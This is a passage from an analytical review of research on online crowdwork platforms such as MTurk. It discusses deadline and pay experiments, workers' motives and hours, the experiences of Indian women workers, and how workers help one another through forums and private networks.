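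Workers with longer deadlines took more time to submit a review after opening it for the last time. The average was 23 seconds under the one-minute deadline, 47 seconds under the one-hour deadline and 66 seconds under the one-day deadline. Workers with the one-day deadline also left reviews waiting for more than four minutes on average. A small group accounted for most of this waiting time, since only about 10 percent of the one-day workers averaged more than two minutes. Workers with longer deadlines took fewer short breaks between reviews, presumably because they could pause during a review.

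Workers given a one-day deadline accepted about 2.6 percent more reviews than those given one minute, and their accuracy was not significantly different. There was little room for a larger gain, because 70 to 80 percent of workers accepted all 100 reviews. Telling people how long a review took slightly reduced the number they accepted but made them more accurate. The longer deadlines did not delay the requester, since each group finished its first 10,000 reviews in about three hours.

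In the second experiment, the team varied the pay as well as the deadline. Of the 1,800 people who signed up, 1,079 completed at least one review.

| Pay per review | Average completed, one-minute deadline | Average completed, one-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 59.4 | 65.9 |
| 4 cents | 64.5 | 75.0 |
| 5 cents | 72.5 | 76.6 |

Accuracy was again about the same, at 88.9 percent with the one-minute deadline and 89.4 percent with the one-day deadline. Yin and colleagues then asked how large a raise would have had the same effect as the longer deadline. Using a statistical model, they estimated that, at four cents a review, the longer deadline led workers to complete 7.02 more reviews, while a one-cent raise led to 5.76 more. The longer deadline was therefore worth 7.02 / 5.76 = 1.22 cents per review. That is equivalent to $2.32 an hour at the 18.9 seconds workers spent on each review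 under the one-minute deadline, or $0.86 an hour at the 51.2 seconds they spent under the one-day deadline.

The team treats $0.86 as the minimum. In an earlier survey of 399 workers, people said they would give up at least $0.83 an hour on average to have a day instead of a minute, and would want at least $1.21 more to lose a day they already had. That agreement is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment chose between more money and more time. The underlying estimate is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with anything from under 1 percent to about 22 percent more completed reviews. One minute is a harsh limit for a half-minute task on a site where the default was an hour, so the $0.86 better reflects the value of avoiding a very tight deadline than the value of flexibility in general.

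The people who spent the most time on MTurk also valued that time the most. The experiment detected no benefit for those who spent up to 10 hours a week there. The estimated benefit was $0.98 an hour for those who spent 11 to 30 hours and $2.37 for those who spent more. This fits Lehdonvirta's account, but the amounts are less certain than they look. The published standard errors, which measure how far chance could move an estimate, are less than a third as large for the two busier groups as for the whole sample, although smaller groups normally have larger errors. The 2.6 percent gain in the first experiment has a similarly small standard error and may be due to chance.

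### Why people said they did it

The four-platform survey asked people for their main reason for doing crowdwork. Depending on the platform, 46 to 71 percent chose earning money. The rest chose self-improvement (gaining experience or new skills) or self-determination (using spare time or being their own boss).

In *More Than Money*, Chen, Suri and Gray (2019) analysed how the 1,729 respondents' answers varied with their circumstances. About two-thirds of the respondents used UHRS. The results are mostly odds ratios. If half of one group does something (odds of one to one), an odds ratio of 2 means that 67 percent of another group does it (odds of two to one).

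Motives differed between platforms. Compared with people who worked mainly for money, those who worked for self-determination had 2.55 times the odds of using UHRS and 0.45 times the odds of using MTurk. People who worked for self-improvement had 3.93 times the odds of using Amara.

People who were younger, had more education, had more sources of income or lived outside the United States were less likely to put money first. For each standard deviation of additional age, the odds of ranking money second instead of first fell by 13 percent. Education had the strongest link with motives other than money. The analysis found no link between sex and the importance of money.

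Gray and Suri conclude that people with other ways to earn are freer to care about things other than money. That is plausible, but the survey asked each person only once, so it cannot show that having more options changed anyone's motives. Someone who finds that a site pays $2 an hour may decide afterwards that they work there for the experience. Earlier research also suggested that Indian workers may be less comfortable naming money as their main reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether MTurk attracted people who cared most about money or those people sought it out.

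### Who worked when

Chen and colleagues also compared when people usually worked, counting 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. as daytime. In the table, a number above 1 means the group named first had higher odds of working then.

| Groups compared | Weekdays | Weekends | Daytime | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 2.40 | 0.68 | 1.53 | 0.52 |
| Bachelor's degree with high school | 2.92 | no clear difference | 1.84 | 0.60 |
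| United States with India | no clear difference | no clear difference | 3.19 | no clear difference |
| Part-time job with full-time job | no clear difference | 0.57 | 2.06 | 0.54 |

The results only partly support the idea that Indians worked at night to match American business hours. Americans were much more likely than Indians to work during the day, but Indians were not clearly more likely to work at night. Country, sex, education, job status, motive and platform together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in weekly hours.

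Women worked about 1.6 hours more than men on weekdays and 0.7 hours less at weekends, but their weekly totals did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that men did crowdwork after their day jobs and women did it when their duties at home allowed. They had already adjusted the figures for whether each person had a full-time job, a part-time job or neither, so men's day jobs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their analysis included no measure of children or housework, so their explanation for women's hours is an inference.

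### Access to income or a second load

Asra, a mother of two in Hyderabad, has the equivalent of a master's degree in engineering from Australia. Her upper-middle-class Muslim family expects her to stay at home, and she says she doesn't want a job outside the home. She tags images on MTurk. When the researchers asked why, she first answered "Money", so she might have given the same survey answer as Joan, but she then explained that she wanted to buy gifts for her family and be part of something.

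Gray and Suri consider two readings of women's home-based work equally valid. It can give women an income they could not otherwise earn, or it can leave them with the whole burden of care and a job as well.

The case for access is strongest where the alternative was no paid work at all. Asra is one example, and Kumuda in Chennai, who came to earn more than her husband, shows that the income could be substantial. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *'Ghost Work' in Modi's India* (2019), a review of the book, puts unemployment among Indian women with degrees at 35 percent in 2017–18, which suggests that many educated women who wanted an outside job could not find one. The figure doesn't describe Asra, since unemployment rates count only people who are looking for work.

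Women worked as many hours as men but at different times, which is the evidence for a second load. If they also did more of the housework and childcare, as research on families generally finds, their total working week was longer. Rajee spent about five hours a day on MTurk, after the children were in bed. Her husband brought her tea if he was awake, which was kind but not the same as taking over the childcare. Asra had a housekeeper, so her load was probably lighter than that of many other women in the survey.

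Both readings can be true of the same woman, because one compares her life with having no income and the other compares it with a fairer division of work at home. The survey could not measure either comparison, because it did not establish what women would have done without crowdwork and the analysis did not count the hours they spent on care.

The survey also collected little information about women who tried crowdwork and gave up, since it mainly reached people who had stayed. If the women with the heaviest care duties left first, the results would make the work look easier to combine with a family than it was. Chen and colleagues note that no study had established whether the workers who left were replaced by people from similar backgrounds. To find out why people left, researchers would have had to enrol them when they opened an account and question them again after they stopped.

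## How workers helped one another

In their 2016 paper, Gray and colleagues argue that crowdworkers help one another find and answer tasks. Requesters have usually assumed that each worker does both alone, because the API through which requesters post tasks has no built-in way for workers to talk to one another.

Requesters rely on workers answering independently when they give the same task to several people and keep the majority answer. Suppose three workers each have an 80 percent chance of labelling a picture correctly. If they work independently, at least two of them will be right 89.6 percent of the time. If one copies another, those two always form the majority, and accuracy falls to 80 percent even though the requester has paid for three answers. Surveys also depend on independence, because 1,000 replies contain less information than they appear to if friends discussed the questions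 first.

Workers are not independent if they tell each other about a task, which affects who takes it, or discuss the answers, which affects what they submit. Only shared answers do much harm to a majority vote on a photograph, but both can harm a survey, since people who recruit their friends tend to recruit people like themselves.

### Three kinds of help in India

The Indian interviewees described helping each other to get onto a platform, to find good tasks and to complete them.

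Joseph, a 22-year-old student and guitarist in Kerala, couldn't open an MTurk account because his identity papers showed an old address. He bought one from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then found a man on Facebook who had an account but no longer worked on MTurk. For 20 percent of Joseph's earnings, the man let him use the account, deposited Amazon's paper cheques and transferred the money to him. Joseph kept about 20,000 rupees ($330) a month, so the man's share would have been about 5,000 rupees.

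Joseph rented his account from a man who took a fifth of his income. Gray and colleagues count this as collaboration, and Joseph considered the man a "work friend", but the man controlled the account on which the rest of Joseph's income depended. Kumuda, the MTurk worker in Chennai, helped others in a less commercial way. She had lost money to sham outsourcing firms before she found MTurk, and her friends trusted the site because she vouched for it. Roughly a quarter of the MTurk workers surveyed in both India and the United States had come to the site through a friend.

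Fareed, who supported his family in Hyderabad through MTurk, belonged to a circle of about 150 workers on Facebook. When one of his closer contacts saw a good task, they would alert him for free by ringing him and hanging up before the call connected, and he would hurry to his computer. He also asked friends whether a requester had approved their work, because requesters were slow to answer questions. He said he had more work rejected when he was new and didn't know the requesters.

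Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple in Chandigarh, admitted "somewhat sheepishly" that they swapped UHRS tasks. Poonam was better at judging search results, while Sanjay, who worked at a graphic design and print shop, took the visual tasks. Swapping probably improved their answers, but Microsoft could not have known whose judgement it was paying for. Kala, the engineer in Bangalore, asked her teenage sons to help her decide whether phrases were obscene, and joked that the boys were better qualified.

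Some of the help was simply companionship. Akbar, a 19-year-old in Hyderabad, stayed awake while working at night by talking to a friend on a free phone connection. When the researchers asked Kala how to improve crowdwork platforms, she told them to open an office where she could meet her co-workers.

### How word of a task spread

The location task measured how often MTurk workers told one another about a task by having them report how they had found this one. It ran for 35 days from 23 April 2014, took less than a minute and paid $0.25. In 41.3 percent of the 4,856 responses, workers said they had found the task through online forums, and in 36.0 percent through MTurk's own search. The rest had found it through friends, by following the requester or in other ways, or declined to say.

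Workers arrived in bursts. On days when more than 100 people did the task, 55.4 percent of them came from forums, compared with 21.8 percent on quieter days. Since the overall share was 41.3 percent, about 58 percent of all workers must have come on the busy days, including roughly 1,560 of the 2,000 who came from forums.

The team searched the forums' archives and found posts about the task that matched many of the bursts. Gray and colleagues caution that it is difficult to establish cause from observational data, but the posts are the most likely explanation because the task and its price stayed the same throughout.

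The 41.3 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary tasks, because this one paid 25 cents for less than a minute's work, or more than $15 an hour, which made it unusually worth recommending. Reading a recommendation is also a weak form of cooperation, since one post can bring in 200 people who never talk to each other.

### Mapping who talked to whom

To find out which workers were in contact with each other, the team posted a second task on MTurk in August and September 2015. Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) describe it in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*. It had five steps:

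1. The worker invented a nickname, so that nobody needed to reveal a real name or MTurk ID.
2. The worker answered nine questions, on matters such as country, approval rate and forum use, and chose who could see each answer.
3. The worker wrote why they had started on MTurk and what kept them there. The team had chosen these questions after asking other workers what they most wanted to know about each other.
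4. The worker paused to exchange nicknames with any MTurk workers they knew, in person, by phone or by message.
5. The worker saw a map of the network so far and could add a link to anyone whose nickname they had. For each link, they reported how the two usually talked and what about.

The task paid a fixed $1 and took about ten minutes. The team paid nothing extra for links because doing so would have encouraged workers to add people they didn't regularly talk to. Workers could return later through a private web address to add or remove links.

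The task was completed by 10,354 workers. Yin and colleagues consider this close to a census of active workers, because an outside estimate had put the pool available to seven research laboratories at about 11,800. Only 1,389 of the workers (13.4 percent) had at least one link. They shared 5,268 links, an average of 7.6 each, but the median was 2 and one worker had 321. The largest group contained 994 of these workers, and the next largest had 49.

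Forums explain much of this pattern. Almost 90 percent of links were between people who talked on a forum, and links tended to join users of the same one. Yin and colleagues tested this tendency for each of the main forums, including HITsWorthTurkingFor, a section of Reddit where workers posted good tasks. A share of 0.48 of the connected workers used it. If forum use made no difference to who was linked, the person at each end of a link would be a Reddit user with probability 0.48 and a non-user with probability 0.52. A link crosses the boundary when the first person is a user and the second is not, or the other way round. The share of crossing links expected by chance is therefore

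2 × 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.50.

The observed share was 0.30. As a check, the team kept the links fixed and reassigned Reddit use at random 1,000 times. Fewer than one run in 1,000 gave a share as low as 0.30.

The test doesn't show whether people met on Reddit or followed their friends there, and many of the links may have been slight. Reddit users were about ten times as likely to be linked to another user who did the task on the same day as to one who did it on a different day. Users of TurkerNation, an older discussion forum, were only about two and a half times as likely. Yin and colleagues suggest that workers used Reddit mainly to alert whoever was online and formed longer relationships on TurkerNation.

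### Forums in America, private contact elsewhere

Workers outside the United States were slightly more likely to be connected than workers in the United States, but they had fewer links each. The two groups also talked in different ways. The lower rows of the table cover linked pairs in which both workers lived in the United States or both lived elsewhere.

| | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
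| Workers who did the task | 9,108 | 1,246 |
| Workers with at least one link | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| Average links per connected worker | 8.19 | 3.96 |
| Pairs who talked on forums | 91.1% | 43.1% |
| Pairs who talked one to one | 11.9% | 76.7% |
| Pairs who discussed tasks | 83.2% | 61.2% |
| Pairs who discussed daily life | 12.5% | 30.2% |

Some pairs used both channels, so those percentages add up to more than 100. The results fit the interviews, in which Fareed and Akbar described relying on phone calls and chat with people they knew. Exclusion may also have contributed, since Gray and colleagues report that users of American forums often shunned Indian workers. Most connected Americans belonged to the large group, while 77.9 percent of connected workers elsewhere belonged to small ones. A study based only on public forums would have missed much of the contact among Indian workers.

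### How far the assumption fails

Gray and colleagues conclude that crowds "are not collections of independent workers". That is too sweeping for MTurk, where 86.6 percent of the workers who did the network task reported no links to other workers. In a May 2019 talk, Gray called collaboration "key" to making the work pay, but she also said that the vast majority of people on the network map had not connected with anybody.

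When survey respondents didn't understand a task's instructions, only about 5 percent said they typically asked on a forum or blog, and another 5 percent asked a friend or relative who did crowdwork. The question didn't cover other kinds of help, so workers who never asked about instructions may still have often heard about good tasks from friends.

The network task could also have missed links. A link appeared only if both people did the task, exchanged nicknames and recorded the connection, and nobody earned anything extra for doing so. A worker whose friend was offline that fortnight would look isolated.

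Workers could also get help without knowing anyone. Among workers with no link to another worker, 55.5 percent said they regularly used a forum. About 39 percent of all workers had no link and did not regularly use a forum, and this group comes closest to the independent worker that requesters imagine. The share of workers in contact with others was therefore 13 percent if reading a forum does not count as contact, and 61 percent if it does.

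Publicity on forums could have pushed these figures up by bringing in connected workers. The team announced the first two test batches on TurkerNation, but those contained only 260 tasks. Even if all the workers who did them were connected, excluding them would lower the connected share only from 13.4 to 11.2 percent. Workers' own posts are harder to allow for, because a forum post could bring in many people, as the location task had shown. Telling workers to exchange nicknames may also have created some of the contact the study recorded. The worker with 321 links is more likely to have posted a nickname publicly than to have had 321 working relationships.

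For requesters, the evidence about who took a task is much stronger than the evidence about how they answered it. The forum bursts show that workers did not arrive independently, and Yin and colleagues found that links tended to join people from the same country and with similar experience. Random assignment still makes the groups in an experiment comparable, although people in different groups may share information. Neither task measured how often workers shared answers. The cases of Poonam, Sanjay and Kala show that it happened, but three cases are too few to estimate how often.

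Gray and colleagues propose separating tasks that need independent answers, such as surveys, from those that don't, such as checking an address. Requesters could then openly allow cooperation on the second kind.

### Did contact make workers more successful?

In their reader's guide, Gray and Suri say that the regular and always-on workers, the groups who kept at the work, shared an "ability to lean on one another". The network task provides some evidence for this. Connected workers reported an average approval rate of 98.6 percent, compared with 97.4 percent for unconnected workers. They were also more likely to be "Masters" (11.4 percent against 6.9 percent), a status Amazon granted to some workers that gave them access to extra tasks.

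Requesters rejected 2.6 percent of unconnected workers' tasks, nearly twice the 1.4 percent they rejected from connected workers. Contact between workers could well have caused some of the difference. Fareed's friends, for example, steered him towards requesters who approved work, which should reduce rejections.

Experience, rather than help from friends, could explain the same gap. More of the connected workers had been on MTurk for over a year (54.9 percent against 45.9 percent), which gave them more time to meet people and learn which tasks to avoid. Workers with many rejections lose access to tasks and may leave before they make friends. Careful people may be more likely both to do good work and to join forums. Workers also reported their own approval rates, which the team couldn't check. Yin and colleagues accept that their data can't establish cause. Their nine questions didn't cover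 earnings or hours, so the network task can't show whether connected workers made more money.

Connected workers also tended to find the network task earlier than isolated workers did. Yin and colleagues suggest that connected workers might take the best-paid tasks before isolated workers see them. If so, some of the benefit of cooperation comes at other workers' expense, and connecting everyone would not make everyone better off. But full-time workers would find new tasks early even without friends, because they are online more.

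### Help built into the platform

LeadGenius and Amara provided much of the help that MTurk workers had to arrange for themselves. LeadGenius put beginners and experienced people on the same team, under a junior manager they could reach at any time during their shift. Workers on the same task could chat, ask for help and keep each other company. The company paid team leaders and junior managers to check work and answer questions. According to a passage from *Ghost Work* on Douban, a Chinese book-review site, LeadGenius also organised teams by country and paid workers to train and hire newcomers.

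The way workers were paid probably mattered as much as chat in whether they helped one another. An MTurk worker who stops to explain a task earns nothing for those minutes. LeadGenius paid by the hour, so workers lost little pay by helping a colleague. Its fixed shifts also meant someone was usually online to ask.

The founders had business reasons for this design. Co-founder Anand Kulkarni said that people on a fair wage were "much less likely to spam you" in Xconomy's *Can Crowdsourcing Make a Dent in Unemployment?* (2011). The platform lets its best workers manage and teach the others, and Kulkarni, Gutheim and colleagues present it in *MobileWorks* (2012) as a way to get more accurate results than an open marketplace.

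Amara began as a volunteer community and added paid work when companies asked for faster results. It used short captioning exercises to judge people's skill, then put translators of similar ability into small teams with a lead translator. Its co-founder Dean Jansen said at Gray's 2019 talk that translators had historically worked alone and that Amara had built its tools to make the work more collaborative.

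Gray and colleagues say that such support "appears to lower the costs" of connecting with and teaching other workers. That is plausible, but comparing these two platforms with MTurk and UHRS can't isolate the effect of design, because the platforms differed in other ways. Subtitling a talk or researching a company gives people more to discuss than labelling a photograph for a few cents. The platforms also paid differently and drew workers from different countries. Gray said in the talk that LeadGenius had moved almost all of its workforce outside the United States, where the law would have treated it as an employer.

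The workers differed too. Amara looked for people with captioning experience, ideally those who had been volunteers, according to *Join the AOD Team!*, a recruitment page for its paid service. Carmela, an aspiring choreographer in Chicago, had studied translation and subtitled TED talks for free before Amara paid her. She could have earned more in less time by promoting products at corporate events but preferred work that mattered to her. Someone like Carmela might help colleagues on any platform. LeadGenius's 90-day trial would tend to remove people who disliked working in a team.

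Even the two hands-off platforms differed. Gray and colleagues found relatively little cooperation on UHRS and think the vendors may be the reason, since each had its own discussion board and workers could see few people outside it. A fair test of design would randomly assign new workers on one platform either to work alone or to join a team with chat and a paid leader, with the same tasks and hourly pay for both groups. It would be easier to follow people who used two platforms, since almost three-quarters of LeadGenius workers also worked on at least one other. Comparing the same people across platforms would rule out differences in personality, but not the effects of pay or the type of work.
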